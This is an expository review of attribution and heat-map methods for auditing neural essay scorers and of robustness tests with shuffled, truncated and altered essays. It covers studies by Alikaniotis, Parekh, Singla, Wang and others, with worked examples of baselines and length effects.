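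If a language model writes comments before it gives a mark, part of the essay's influence on the mark passes through the comments. The usual approach computes attributions for each generated token and adds up the parts that belong to the input, which leaves out this indirect influence. Walker and Ewetz's method includes it. Suppose that a mark depends 20 per cent on the essay directly and 80 per cent on the comment "weak evidence", and that the comment depends entirely on the second paragraph. The method attributes that 80 per cent to the second paragraph. In tests on several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, it made the attributions more faithful, with average gains of up to 40 per cent. It sets all negative influences to 0 to keep the calculation stable, so an auditor cannot use it to find the words that lowered a mark. For a model that outputs only a single token as the score, it gives the same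 result as the usual approach.

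## The first word-level maps of a neural essay scorer

A neural scorer has no list of features and weights to inspect. In work sponsored by the examinations organisation Cambridge Assessment, Alikaniotis and colleagues therefore added what they called a preliminary method for colouring the words of an essay. The colours describe the word vectors, so what the maps can show depends partly on how those vectors were produced.

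### Word vectors trained on essay scores

A small network trains the word vectors before the scorer processes any essays. In the best version, this network takes nine consecutive words at a time, joins their vectors (200 numbers each) into one row and passes the row through a hidden layer of 100 units. It then outputs a rating of how well the words fit together and a predicted score for the essay they came from.

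To train the first output, the program makes corrupted copies of each real sequence s by replacing one word with a random one. If s′ is a corrupted copy and f is the network's rating, the context loss is

$$L_{\text{context}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - f(s) + f(s')\big)$$

The loss reaches 0 once the real sequence rates at least one point above the copy. If the real sequence gets 0.7 and the copy 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Training on this loss alone produces ordinary word vectors. The second output adds a score loss, which is the squared error between the predicted and actual essay scores. The total is

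$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{context}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{score}}$$

An automatic search for the best settings consistently chose α = 0.1, which gives the score loss nine times the weight of the context loss. The resulting vectors, which the paper calls score-specific word embeddings, separate "computer" from "copmuter".

Alikaniotis and colleagues conclude that the score loss was necessary, because the rank correlation between predicted and human scores fell to 0.15 at α = 1, where the vectors contain no score information. But a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with vectors trained only on Google News articles reached 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the best score-specific version. The drop to 0.15 may therefore be due more to a weakness in their context training than to the lack of score information.

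Every nine-word sequence from an essay has the whole essay's score as its target, so a clumsy sentence and a good one in an essay that scored 10 both have a target of 10. Words such as "is" and "to" appear at every score, so they carry little information. The loss does not distinguish a misspelling, which a rubric may penalise, from a topic word that happens to be more common in good essays. The essays also seem to have kept the scales of their own prompts. If so, words typical of prompt 8, which has a maximum score of 60, would become associated with high scores regardless of the essays' quality.

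The LSTM that processes these vectors has two layers in the best version and runs through the essay in both directions. The LSTM layer has only ten units, the smallest size tried in the search. This second stage of training also continues to adjust the word vectors, using the errors in the predicted scores.

### How the method colours a word

The method adapts an idea that Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) applied to film reviews in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*. Their network classified reviews as positive or negative. To find the words behind a positive classification, they set the correct label to "negative" and computed the gradient of the loss at each word. They used the size of the gradient as the measure of the word's importance. With a similar calculation for sentences, they selected the most important ones as a summary.

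An essay score has no opposite, so Alikaniotis and colleagues use two pretend answers. The LSTM first reads the essay and predicts a score $\hat{y}$. The software then treats the highest possible score for that prompt as the correct one, computes the squared error and works backwards to find the gradient of the error at each word's vector. In ordinary training it would now adjust the network, but here it changes nothing and only records the length of each gradient vector. It repeats the calculation with the lowest possible score, which the paper sets at 0. The value of word t is the first length minus the second:

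$$q_t = \left\|\frac{\partial (\hat{y}-y_{\max})^2}{\partial e_t}\right\| - \left\|\frac{\partial (\hat{y}-y_{\min})^2}{\partial e_t}\right\|$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector of word t, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Finally, the software colours each word on a scale from dark red for low quality to dark green for high quality.

The formula is based on the idea that a good word needs little adjustment for the essay to reach the highest score and a lot for it to reach the lowest. A good word should therefore have a small first term and a large second term, which makes its value negative.

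This reasoning treats the length of a gradient as how much a word's vector needs to change. Denil and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, taking a large gradient to mark a word that needs to change least to affect the output most. They are right for small changes. Suppose the score's gradient has length 0.05 at one word and 0.01 at another. Raising the score by 0.1 points requires moving the first vector by at least 2 units and the second by at least 10. A training step still adjusts the first word's vector more, because the score responds more strongly to it.

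### The examples

The paper illustrates the method with seven short excerpts from essays. Alikaniotis and colleagues report that the method did particularly well with correctly placed punctuation and with grammatical links between distant words, such as "are" and "researching" in one sentence. It also caught words of the wrong class, such as the noun in "Being patience" and the "and" in "the internet is highly and". It handled proper names badly, and it gave a poor colour to "satisfied" in "which leaves the reader satisfied", where the word is correct.

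The paper calls this last case a false negative, meaning that the map did not mark a good word as good. This is a judgement about plausibility, because it compares the map with a reader's opinion of the word. If the scorer did lower the mark because of "satisfied", the map was accurate and the fault lay in the scorer. Good colours for punctuation are similarly ambiguous, because a scorer that responded to correct punctuation and one that responded to any comma might produce the same map.

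Deleting "satisfied" and rescoring the essay would have helped settle the matter, but the paper reports no such test. It also doesn't explain how the authors chose the seven excerpts or report how often the colours looked wrong in other essays. Length is the only superficial feature it examines quantitatively, and it concludes that length had no strong effect.

The authors acknowledge that the software cannot tell a correct use of a word from an incorrect use of the same word elsewhere in the essay, because it computes the gradients only at the end. They suggest supplying a pretend score after every word, which would take a great deal of computation, or feeding the network shorter pieces of text.

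An easier solution may be for the map to use a separate gradient for each occurrence of a word. All occurrences share one vector in the network's vocabulary table, and training adds up their gradients to update it. If "patience" has a gradient of (0.03, 0) where the student uses it well and (−0.03, 0) where the student uses it badly, the sum is (0, 0) and the word seems to have no effect. But backpropagation calculates the gradient at each position before adding them, so the separate gradients are available to the map.

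### Every word in an essay gets the same sign

There is a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss but which follows from its formula. For one essay and a pretend score $\tilde{y}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial (\hat{y}-\tilde{y})^2}{\partial e_t} = 2(\hat{y}-\tilde{y})\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_t}$$

The factor $2(\hat{y}-\tilde{y})$ is the same for every word in the essay, because the essay has only one predicted score. Taking the length of the vector turns this factor into its absolute value, and subtracting the result for the lowest score from the result for the highest gives

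$$q_t = 2\big(|\hat{y}-y_{\max}| - |\hat{y}-y_{\min}|\big)\,\left\|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial e_t}\right\|$$

A length cannot be negative, so the bracket alone decides the sign of $q_t$, and the bracket contains nothing about the word.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 12 and the predicted score is 8. The factor is then 2(4 − 8) = −8 for every word. If the score's gradient has length 0.05 at one word and 0.01 at another, the first word gets −0.4 and the second gets −0.08. Every other word in the essay also gets a negative value, so by the paper's reasoning all the words are good, including any misspellings. The table shows the same two words at other predicted scores, with their gradients unchanged.

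| Predicted score | Factor | Word with gradient length 0.05 | Word with gradient length 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −8 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 10 | −16 | −0.80 | −0.16 |

If an essay scores below the middle of the scale, all its words count as bad. If it scores exactly 6, they all get 0, however strongly the score depends on them. Within one essay, the values rank the words by how sensitive the score is to them, but don't show whether a word raises or lowers it.

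A map that shows both red and green words in one essay must therefore involve a further step, such as rescaling the values around the essay's average. The paper describes the range of colours but not how values are converted into colours. Rescaling would not recover the missing information. With a predicted score of 8, the two words' values average −0.24. The more sensitive word is below that average and would be green, and the other would be red. With a predicted score of 4, the average is 0.24 and the colours swap, although neither word's effect on the score has changed.

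If the authors did rescale in this way, a red "satisfied" in a high-scoring essay would mean only that the scorer hardly responded to the word. The same could be true of proper names, since many are too rare for training to have changed their vectors much.

The method uses only the length of the gradient, so it loses the direction of a word's effect. Suppose two words have the same vector, (2, 1), and the score's gradient is (0.03, 0.04) at the first and (−0.03, −0.04) at the second. Both gradients have length 0.05, so the 2016 formula gives the words identical values. Multiplying each gradient by the vector gives 0.10 for the first word and −0.10 for the second. Denil and colleagues had already used a product of this kind for whole sentences, though only to rank them by importance.

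### Later tests on marked errors

Marek Rei, a member of the 2016 team, co-wrote two follow-up studies that tested related methods on essays in which people had marked the errors. Both studies used answers that learners of English wrote for the First Certificate in English exam.

*An Error-Oriented Approach to Word Embedding Pre-Training* (Farag, Rei and Briscoe, 2017) rebuilt the network behind the score-specific vectors and used its two outputs to rank short word sequences from most to least likely to contain an error. The ranking was measured by average precision, which is high when the sequences that contain errors come near the top. On three-word sequences, average precision was 0.251 for the network and 0.258 for random scores. On nine-word sequences, with a larger training set, it was 0.480 for the network and 0.494 for random scores. Random scores do better on longer sequences because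 more of them contain an error. A network trained directly on the marked errors reached 0.472 in the first test and 0.539 in the second.

Essays with a larger share of erroneous words tend to score lower in this exam (rank correlation −0.63). The score-based training still failed to locate the errors, probably because many of them are not misspellings like "copmuter". A misspelling has its own vector, which training can move towards low scores. But in "The problems started in at the box office", where Farag and colleagues show a wrong preposition followed by its correction, the error is "in", a word good writers use constantly. This result concerns the word vectors and the small network that trains them. The LSTM's maps could have done better, because the LSTM reads the whole essay.

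In *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, Rei and Søgaard (2018) tested gradient lengths. They trained networks to judge whether a sentence contained an error, calculated the loss as if the correct answer were "no error", and recorded the length of the loss gradient at each word. Using a single assumed answer suits this task because the aim is only to find the words behind a verdict of "error". Gradient lengths vary with the sentence's length and predicted score, so they flagged a word only if its value was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for its sentence.

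The networks were good at detecting whether a sentence contained an error, with an F-score of about 85 per cent (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms). They were much worse at locating the errors. The gradient method flagged only 16 to 18 per cent of the erroneous words, and fewer than three in ten of the words it flagged were errors. A modified form of attention found 30 per cent, with a similar share of its flags correct, although Rei and Søgaard had added training objectives that pushed its weights towards usable word labels. The task itself is difficult, since even a network trained on text with the erroneous words marked found only 27 per cent of errors, with about half its flags correct.

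Unlike the seven excerpts of 2016, these figures cover a whole test set, and they are a reason not to treat the darkest words on a gradient map as a student's mistakes. They don't establish whether the gradients were faithful, because a network may recognise a faulty sentence from a word next to the error. An accurate map would then highlight that word and score worse for it.

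## A case where the maps pointed to superficial cues: three scorers under integrated gradients

Integrated gradients keeps the sign of each word's attribution, which gradient lengths discard. Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!*, used it to map how two neural scorers graded ASAP essays, then altered the essays to see how the scores changed. An extended version by Singla and colleagues (2021) added a third scorer, built on BERT, and the opinions of two human raters. They concluded that the scorers treat an essay as a bag of words, meaning that the score depends on which words occur and how often, but not on their order. The figures below come from the 2021 version unless the text names the 2020 one.

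### The scorers and the baseline

The first scorer, SkipFlow, starts from ready-made GloVe word vectors and also uses the network's intermediate states from different points in the essay, which its designers intended to capture coherence and flow. The memory network stores some graded answers for each mark and uses them to score new essays. The BERT-based scorer computes its score from the pooled vectors of BERT's last layer. Average QWK over the eight ASAP prompts was 0.764 for SkipFlow, 0.78 for the memory network and 0.74 for BERT. The team tested each of the 24 combinations of scorer and prompt on 100 essays.

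The paper doesn't make fully clear how much BERT itself was trained. It describes a scorer that uses BERT's vectors and reports that fine-tuning BERT made no statistically significant difference. But the learning rate in its appendix, 0.00002, is typical of fine-tuning. Whether BERT was fine-tuned matters because later studies of fine-tuned transformers reached a different result on word order.

Singla and colleagues state that the attributions add up to the essay's score, which is true only if the all-zero baseline scores 0. The paper doesn't report the baseline scores, but one of its tests suggests that the memory network's baseline score was well above 0. In that test, the team removed words from essays on prompt 7, which are scored from 0 to 30. With every word removed, the memory network's score was on average only 6 points lower than for the full essay.

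An essay that scored 16 would therefore still get about 10 points with all its text removed. The empty essay in this test may not be exactly the same input as the all-zero baseline. If the two are close, the attributions for the 16-point essay divide only about 6 points among its words and leave the other 10 unattributed.

### What the maps highlighted

The paper shows maps for an essay that scored 3 out of 6 on prompt 2, about censorship in libraries. SkipFlow's credit went only to words in the first 30 per cent of the essay. The memory network's credit was spread over the whole text, and most of BERT's went to the marker tokens at the start and end. The table gives a selection of the words the team listed as having the strongest and weakest attributions.

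| Scorer | Most positive | Most negative | Little or no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | of, offensive, movies, censorship | the, I, to, in | it, but, their, from |
| Memory network | to, of, are, children | I, shelf, libraries, music | you, the, think, offensive |
| BERT | the, to, and, was | I, said, a, time | and, my, patient |

The memory network's list would worry an auditor, because function words such as "to" and "of" raised the score, while the topic words "libraries" and "music" lowered it. But the paper does not say whether the team ranked words by their average or total attribution. If they used the total, common words could rank highest just because they occur often.

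Singla and colleagues describe SkipFlow's top words as mostly relevant to the construct. But "offensive" and "censorship" appear in the essay question, so a student can copy them without having anything to say about censorship. The list alone cannot show whether SkipFlow responds to discussion of the topic or to the topic's vocabulary.

BERT's list is harder to interpret. The word "and" appears among both the most positive words and those with little credit. The list also includes "patient", which is odd for essays about libraries but natural for prompt 7, which asks for a story about patience. The BERT words may therefore come from a different prompt, although the paper labels the whole list as prompt 2.

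The credit that BERT's marker tokens receive depends on the baseline. Integrated gradients assigns credit only to tokens that differ between the essay and the baseline, so markers present in both would have received none. Because the markers received most of the credit, the baseline must have replaced them with zeros along with the words.

Every essay contains these markers, so they can't explain why one essay scores higher than another. An auditor who wants to know what the student's words contributed should keep the markers in the baseline, as the team did with the memory network's stored answers.

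### What a bag-of-words scorer's map would look like

Suppose a scorer adds up the vectors of an essay's words, $s = \sum_t e_t$, and computes the score G(s) from this sum alone. The sum is the same in any order, so this is a bag-of-words scorer. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients gives word t the attribution

$$\phi_t = e_t \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla G(\alpha s)\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the same for every word in the essay, so if "books" occurs six times, all six occurrences get the same attribution. In another essay the sum s is different, which changes the integral, and the attribution for "books" may even change from positive to negative.

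The memory network's maps roughly fit this description. Singla and colleagues found that a word generally had the same sign throughout an essay, even in very different contexts, but could have the opposite sign in another essay. In SkipFlow's maps, repeated words also commonly kept the same sign, with "books" and "magazines" always negative and "censored" always positive. But these maps fit less well because they showed credit only for the first 30 per cent of an essay, and a bag-of-words scorer has no information about word position.

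A scorer that does use word order could also produce a map in which repeated words share a sign. The team drew a hypothesis from the maps but had to change the essays and score them again to test it.

### Essays reduced to their most credited words

The team ranked each essay's words by attribution and removed them in steps, lowest-ranked first. With a quarter of the words removed, BERT's QWK was still at least 95 per cent of its original value, and the paper reports that the other two scorers withstood the removal of even more words. The team also started with an empty essay and added words, highest-ranked first.

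In their most striking example, Parekh and colleagues cut an essay to the 40 per cent of words with the highest attributions and then shuffled them. The unreadable result scored 26 out of 30 with SkipFlow, 15 with the memory network and 5 with BERT, against 25, 16 and 4 for the original essay. In the 2020 version, a similar example scored 21 with SkipFlow and 18 with the memory network, against 20 and 18 for the original. They called these texts "word-soups". The 2021 paper concludes that the scorers base their scores on only 30 to 50 per cent of the words.

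The paper's appendix gives averages for the essays on prompt 7, and they support this conclusion much better for SkipFlow than for BERT. The table shows the percentage of essays whose scores fell after the cut, and how many points out of 30 those scores fell on average.

| Words kept | SkipFlow | Memory network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9%, by 0.1 | 3%, by less than 0.1 | 92%, by 1.5 |
| 60% | 17%, by 0.3 | 39%, by 0.4 | 99%, by 4.2 |
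| 40% | 44%, by 1.1 | 88%, by 1.7 | 99.6%, by 6.9 |
| 20% | 79%, by 4.4 | 95%, by 4.1 | 99%, by 9.3 |
| None | 100%, by 18.3 | 95%, by 6.0 | 100%, by 15.6 |

These figures include two corrections. The appendix gives changes as percentages of the score range, but BERT's entries, such as 0.23, appear to be fractions, because a companion table gives its falls as 5 to 22 per cent. The appendix also lists SkipFlow's fall for an empty essay in the column for rises, although every essay's score fell.

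When essays were cut to 40 per cent of their words, BERT scored nearly all of them lower, by about 7 points on average. The essay that rose from 4 to 5 was an exception, but its score had little room to fall. The memory network's loss of 1.7 points is 29 per cent of the 6-point difference between its scores for an empty essay and a full one. The equivalent figure is 44 per cent for BERT and only 6 per cent for SkipFlow.

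SkipFlow's results are also hard to reconcile. When the team kept the top 80 per cent of the words, 65 per cent of essays scored higher, by about a point, which makes sense if the missing words had negative attributions. But when they removed the bottom 20 per cent, which should leave much the same text, 96 per cent of essays scored lower, by about 3 points. Parekh and colleagues note that the two procedures are not mirror images, because every added or removed word changes the other words' attributions. Still, in the 2020 version of their paper, the same removal lowered only 18 per cent of SkipFlow's scores, by about 0.3 points. The memory network's removal figures are the same in both versions, and the 2021 paper does not explain why SkipFlow's changed.

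The attributions evidently did help to identify words that had little effect on the memory network's scores. In the 2020 version, removing the 20 per cent of words with the lowest attributions changed the scores by less than 1 per cent, whereas an earlier study that removed a similar number of words at random found a drop of 20 per cent. The 2021 version makes the same comparison with 40 per cent of the words.

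### Shuffled essays

Keeping all the words but changing their order tests the bag-of-words hypothesis more directly. Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's scores by 10 per cent, the memory network's by 2 per cent and BERT's by 3 per cent. Of the scores that changed, about half rose and half fell, whereas a scorer that took organisation into account should have lowered nearly all of them. Shuffling individual words gave similar results. The 2020 version gives changes of about 7 per cent for SkipFlow and 1 per cent for the memory network.

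A true bag-of-words scorer would give an essay the same score however it was shuffled. The memory network and BERT come close to this, but SkipFlow does not. Parekh and colleagues use SkipFlow's attribution maps to explain its larger score changes. If only the first 30 per cent of the essay counts, shuffling changes which sentences are in that part. This explanation is plausible, and the team could have tested it by scoring each essay without its last 70 per cent, but neither version of the paper reports such a test.

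Singla and colleagues also report that shuffling the sentences changed the attributions by less than 0.002 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the changes in scores. Shuffling doesn't alter an all-zero baseline, so by completeness the sum of the attributions must change by exactly as much as the score. If a 250-word essay falls from 20 points to 18, for example, its attributions must fall by 2 points in total, or an average of 0.008 points per word. That is 0.04 per cent of the original score, 20 times the reported limit. The team may have averaged over all the essays, so that rises and falls cancelled out, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The changes in scores are the better evidence.

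Shuffled essays were easy to detect. The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, on normal essays and used it to measure how predictable each text was. Using this measure, a simple outlier detector recognised shuffled essays with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy on the three prompts shown. Training probably did little to teach the scorers the same distinction. Their training essays came from students, who seldom put their sentences in random order, so a scorer could predict the marks well without checking the order.

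### False statements and substituted words

To test whether the scorers detected falsehoods, the team used 100 essays per prompt with false statements added by an earlier study. One story about patience began with the claim that the world is flat. The claim had positive attributions in all three scorers. Adding it raised SkipFlow's score from 24 to 25 and BERT's from 21 to 22, while the memory network's stayed at 18.

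The memory network's result shows that words can receive positive credit without raising the score. Its score was the same before and after, so if the baseline score was also the same, the attributions summed to the same total, and any credit given to the false claim had to come from other words. The other scorers' one-point rise doesn't show that they reward falsehood either, because a true statement in the same place might have had the same effect, and the paper doesn't make that comparison. The example does show that none of the scorers lowered the essay's score for an absurd and irrelevant opening.

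The position of the false statement also mattered. In the 2020 version, for both SkipFlow and the memory network, about 70 per cent of the statement's words were in the top fifth of the essay's attributions when it came at the beginning, but only 30 per cent when it came at the end. This fits SkipFlow's bias toward the beginning of an essay, but it is evidence against treating the memory network as a pure bag-of-words scorer.

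In another test, the team replaced the top and bottom tenths of words by attribution with their nearest GloVe neighbours, such as "cleverness" for "agility". Scores changed by 9.8 per cent for SkipFlow (4.8 per cent in the 2020 version), 2.4 per cent for the memory network and 3 per cent for BERT. The paper takes this as a sign that the scorers are insensitive to changes in meaning.

For SkipFlow, however, the test is biased towards small score changes. SkipFlow starts from GloVe vectors, and the team chose replacement words whose GloVe vectors were close to those of the originals, so the network received nearly the same input. Its scores still changed by almost 10 per cent, which suggests that it was fairly sensitive to the choice of words.

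### Do rare words pay?

Critics of automated scoring have long complained that it rewards obscure vocabulary. Much of the evidence comes from the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical-looking but nonsensical essays full of difficult words. Its creators got high marks for these essays from e-rater.

Parekh and colleagues generated 15 BABEL essays and computed attribution maps for them. In the memory network's maps, rare words such as "forbearance", "legerdemain" and "propinquity" received negative credit, while more common ones such as "establishment" and "celebration" received positive credit. The 2021 version reports this pattern for "the models" in general, but the 2020 version reports it only for the memory network and says that SkipFlow behaved differently. Singla and colleagues report no evidence that complex words earn better scores.

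This is weaker than it may sound, because it rests entirely on the maps. The attribution of "forbearance" compares it with a vector of zeros, so it doesn't show whether the word scores higher than "patience", which is what a student would want to know. Finding out would require replacing one with the other and rescoring the essay. The complaint about e-rater also concerned a different kind of program, with features chosen by hand, so a result for the memory network doesn't refute it.

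Nonsense could still score well despite the negative credit. One BABEL essay on patience got 22 out of 30 from SkipFlow and 18 from the memory network. The memory network also gave 18 to the real story about a cheerleading competition with the false claim added. An auditor who saw only the negative colours on the rare words might have expected the scorer to reject the BABEL essay.

### The human raters

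The small changes in score are a fault only if the altered essays deserved different marks. To find out, Singla and colleagues asked two expert raters, each with more than five years' experience in language testing, to compare altered essays with the originals. The raters saw 50 examples from each test and said whether the score should change and, if so, in which direction.

For the essays with missing words, shuffled text or false statements, both raters said every time that the score should fall. They often commented that they couldn't understand the altered version. For the essays with substituted words, they recommended a lower score in 78 per cent of cases. The paper gives their agreement as a kappa of 0.85 for the substituted words and 1.0 for the other tests. (Strictly, kappa has no value if both raters give the same answer every time, because the formula then divides zero by zero.)

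The raters' verdict is strong evidence that the scorers were wrong to give higher scores to about half of the shuffled essays whose scores changed. It is weaker evidence of how large the error was, because the team didn't ask the raters to mark the altered essays. Raters will also notice the damage more easily when they see both versions side by side than when they mark the shuffled version alone. If the raters would have taken off only one point out of 30, a scorer that took off none was nearly right.

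### Inserted words and a detector

In the tests described so far, large changes to an essay made little difference to its score. Singla and colleagues also found that inserting just a few words could considerably raise or lower the scores of many essays, while the raters thought these insertions deserved a slightly lower score. The insertions are the study's clearest evidence of reliance on a superficial feature, because the team changed almost nothing else in the essays.

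The maps helped to identify essays with inserted words. These words drew on average about three times as much attribution as words in a normal essay. The team trained a small recurrent network to recognise such essays from their sequence of attributions alone, and it classified 94.3 per cent of test essays correctly. On the three prompts for which the paper gives a comparison, this network was right 90 to 99 per cent of the time, while a similar network that used BERT's internal vectors was right 60 to 74 per cent of the time.

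Half of the test essays contained inserted words, far more than an exam board would expect. Suppose instead that only 1 in 100 essays contained them, and that the detector misclassified 5.7 per cent of both normal and altered essays. Out of 10,000 essays, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 564. Only about one in seven flagged essays would have been altered, so a person would still need to read them.

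The team also ran a small pilot with a language-testing company, in which three experts and 20 paid test-takers tried to fool the company's scorer. The detectors caught most kinds of attempt, with an F-score of 0.89, but managed only 0.48 on bad grammar and partial repetition of the question, which honest candidates also produce.

### Shuffling tests on later scorers

In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of an Automated Writing Evaluation System*, Myers and Wilson (2023) later repeated the shuffling test on another scorer, MI Write, a commercial program that scores six traits separately, including organisation and idea development. They took 100 persuasive essays from grades 7 and 8, shuffled the sentences of each one 30 times, and compared the average scores of the shuffled versions with the scores of the original.

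The organisation and idea development scores did not consistently fall. In more than a third of the essays, at least one of the two rose significantly. One essay about the benefits of computers scored 23.5 in total. A shuffled version, which opened with a sentence about moving from New York and put "Lastly" in the third sentence, scored 23.7, and its organisation score stayed at 3.6. MI Write may not be a neural scorer, so the result can't be attributed to neural networks in particular. But the scores were averaged over 30 shuffles, so a few lucky arrangements are unlikely to explain it.

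Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, tested fine-tuned transformers and language models with the same changes. They used 1,100 TOEFL essays by learners of English, which raters had graded low, medium or high. The transformers were BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each gave probabilities for the three grades, which Wang and colleagues converted into an expected score from 1 to 5. The language models received an instruction but no example essays.

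In one version of each essay, software swapped 30 per cent of the words in half the sentences. In two others, only the order of the sentences changed, either within each paragraph or across the whole essay. The table shows the average change in score and each scorer's agreement with the raters on the original essays.

| Scorer | QWK | Words swapped | Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | Sentences shuffled across the essay |
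|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.736 | −1.26 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | 0.739 | −1.13 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| DeBERTa | 0.741 | −1.24 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.408 | −0.59 | −0.31 | −0.42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.380 | −0.80 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.297 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.390 | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.19 |

The fine-tuned transformers clearly took word order into account, unlike bag-of-words scorers. Swapping words lowered scores by more than a point, nearly a third of the scale, although each essay still contained the same words. Wang and colleagues note that this differs from the 2021 finding. The difference may come from the fine-tuning or from the essays. Word swaps look like grammatical errors, and raters of learners' English probably give grammar more weight than raters of the ASAP essays did.

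The two studies agree about sentence order. Shuffling the sentences across the essay lowered BERT's scores by only 0.01 points on average. The confidence interval extends only about 0.006 points either side of that average, which rules out large rises and falls that cancel out. If it is a 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation of the changes is about $0.006 \times \sqrt{1100}/1.96$, or 0.1 points, so hardly any essay's score changed much. These scorers respond to the order of words within a sentence but hardly at all to the order of the sentences.

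The language models lowered their scores more when the sentences were out of order, by 0.19 to 0.42 points for shuffling across the essay. They also agreed much less with the raters, so an auditor who looked only at QWK would have chosen the scorers least sensitive to organisation. Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a few hundred essays brought its agreement close to BERT's without removing its sensitivity to such changes. They did not ask people to mark the shuffled essays, so it is unclear whether a loss of 0.3 points is too small. Newer language models have replaced all four and may respond differently.

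Wang and colleagues are only partly right to suggest that integrated gradients may have missed cohesion and syntax in the 2021 study because it does not address interactions between tokens. If two words raise the score only in combination, integrated gradients divides their joint effect between them. But the map then shows two coloured words without indicating that the credit depended on their order or on each other.

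Even if a score changes little after shuffling, the scorer may still have used word order. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) found that scrambling affects language models less when word order adds little information and can be recovered from the other words. Most readers can work out the original sentence from "tail its chased dog the", and a language model may do something similar. The effect also depended on the task. Scrambling rarely changed a model's judgement of whether a film review was positive, but it could make judgements of whether one statement follows from another almost random.

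An essay scorer might likewise recover some of the original order from words such as "firstly" and "lastly". Such a scorer would not be a bag-of-words model, but it would be just as bad for testing organisation, because a student who wrote the sentences in the shuffled order would get the same mark.

Tests with repeated text also suggest that results for one kind of scorer may not carry over to another. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES* (Ravindran and Choi, 2025) found that duplicating text could inflate the scores given by a fine-tuned DeBERTa model. *Measuring What Matters – or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that a scorer using a large language model tended instead to give lower marks to answers with duplicated passages.

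## Length and other properties that no single word carries

If duplicating part of an essay raises its score, the reason may be that the essay is now longer. A heat map can only colour words, so it either attributes the effect of length to individual words or omits it.

A scorer with a known formula shows how both can happen. Suppose it computes

$$\text{score} = 1 + 0.01\,n + 0.5\,h$$

where n is the number of words and h is 1 if "however" appears and 0 if it doesn't. A 300-word essay that uses "however" once scores 1 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 4.5. Length is worth six times as much as "however" in this essay, so an audit ought to find length first.

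### One essay, two baselines

The baseline is the empty essay, which scores 1, leaving 3.5 points to divide among the words. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders of adding the words. Every word adds 0.01 wherever it comes in the order, because it makes the essay one word longer, and "however" adds another 0.5. So "however" gets 0.51 and each of the other 299 words gets 0.01, for a total of 3.5.

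These values are correct, but the map is misleading. Length supplies 3.0 of the 3.5 points, spread thinly across all the words. If the darkest green stands for 0.51, the other words get 2 per cent of the full colour, which most readers will see as white. They will notice one bright word and are likely to conclude that the scorer rewards linking words. A map that colours only the ten highest-ranked words omits 2.9 of the 3 points for length, and LIME's penalty on long explanations may set all 299 small values to 0.

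If the auditor masks the words instead of deleting them, and the scorer counts each mask token as a word, the baseline is 300 mask tokens and scores 4.0. The remaining 0.5 points are all attributed to "however", and the other words get exactly 0. The 3 points for length are now part of the baseline score, which most heat maps don't display.

Deleting one word at a time gives 0.01 and 0.51 again, but only because the formula adds the same amount for every word. Suppose the scorer instead added 0.012 points per word up to 250 words and nothing after that. The 300-word essay would still get 3 points for length, and deleting any one word would not change that. Leave-one-out deletion would therefore attribute nothing to length, while Shapley values would still give each word 0.01 points for length.

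With a real network, it is harder to predict where the credit for length will go. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline keeps the number of positions the same. If the network adds up its word vectors, a longer essay tends to produce a larger sum. That sum is zero at the baseline, so the credit for length spreads over the words. A transformer also has information about positions, so it may score 300 empty positions as a long essay, in which case the credit for length stays in the baseline score.

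### Choosing a baseline and checking for length

A baseline can reveal the effect of a property only if it differs from the essay in that property. To measure what length contributes, an auditor needs a shorter baseline, such as an empty essay. A masked baseline of the same length is better for finding which words matter in an essay of that length.

Using both baselines gives an estimate of the length effect. In the example, the masked baseline scores 4.0 and the empty one scores 1.0, and the difference of 3.0 is exactly what length contributes. With a real scorer, the estimate needs further checking, because neither input resembles a student's essay and the network may respond to them oddly.

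Comparing essays of different lengths is more reliable than looking at one map. The table applies the formula to three essays.

| Essay | Score | Empty baseline: its score | Sum of attributions | Masked baseline: its score | Sum of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, no "however" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 300 words, one "however" | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 500 words, no "however" | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

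The auditor should plot both the sum of the attributions and the baseline score against length. The sum rises with length when the baseline is empty, but when the baseline is masked, the baseline score rises instead, so an auditor who plotted only the sum would wrongly conclude that length doesn't matter.

However, a sum of attributions that rises with essay length doesn't prove that the scorer rewards length when the baseline is empty. By completeness, the sum is the essay's score minus the baseline's score. The empty baseline always has the same score, so the plot is the plot of scores against length, shifted down by that score. It will rise whenever longer essays score higher, even if they score higher because they are better.

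The median attribution helps distinguish a scorer that rewards length from one that rewards something longer essays tend to contain more of. Suppose a second scorer ignores length but gives 0.5 points for each reason, and students offer about one reason every 50 words. A 300-word essay then earns 3 points for six reasons, and the sum of the attributions rises by 0.01 per word on average, just as it does with the length scorer. But if only a few words in each reason get the credit, the median attribution is 0, compared with 0.01 for the length scorer.

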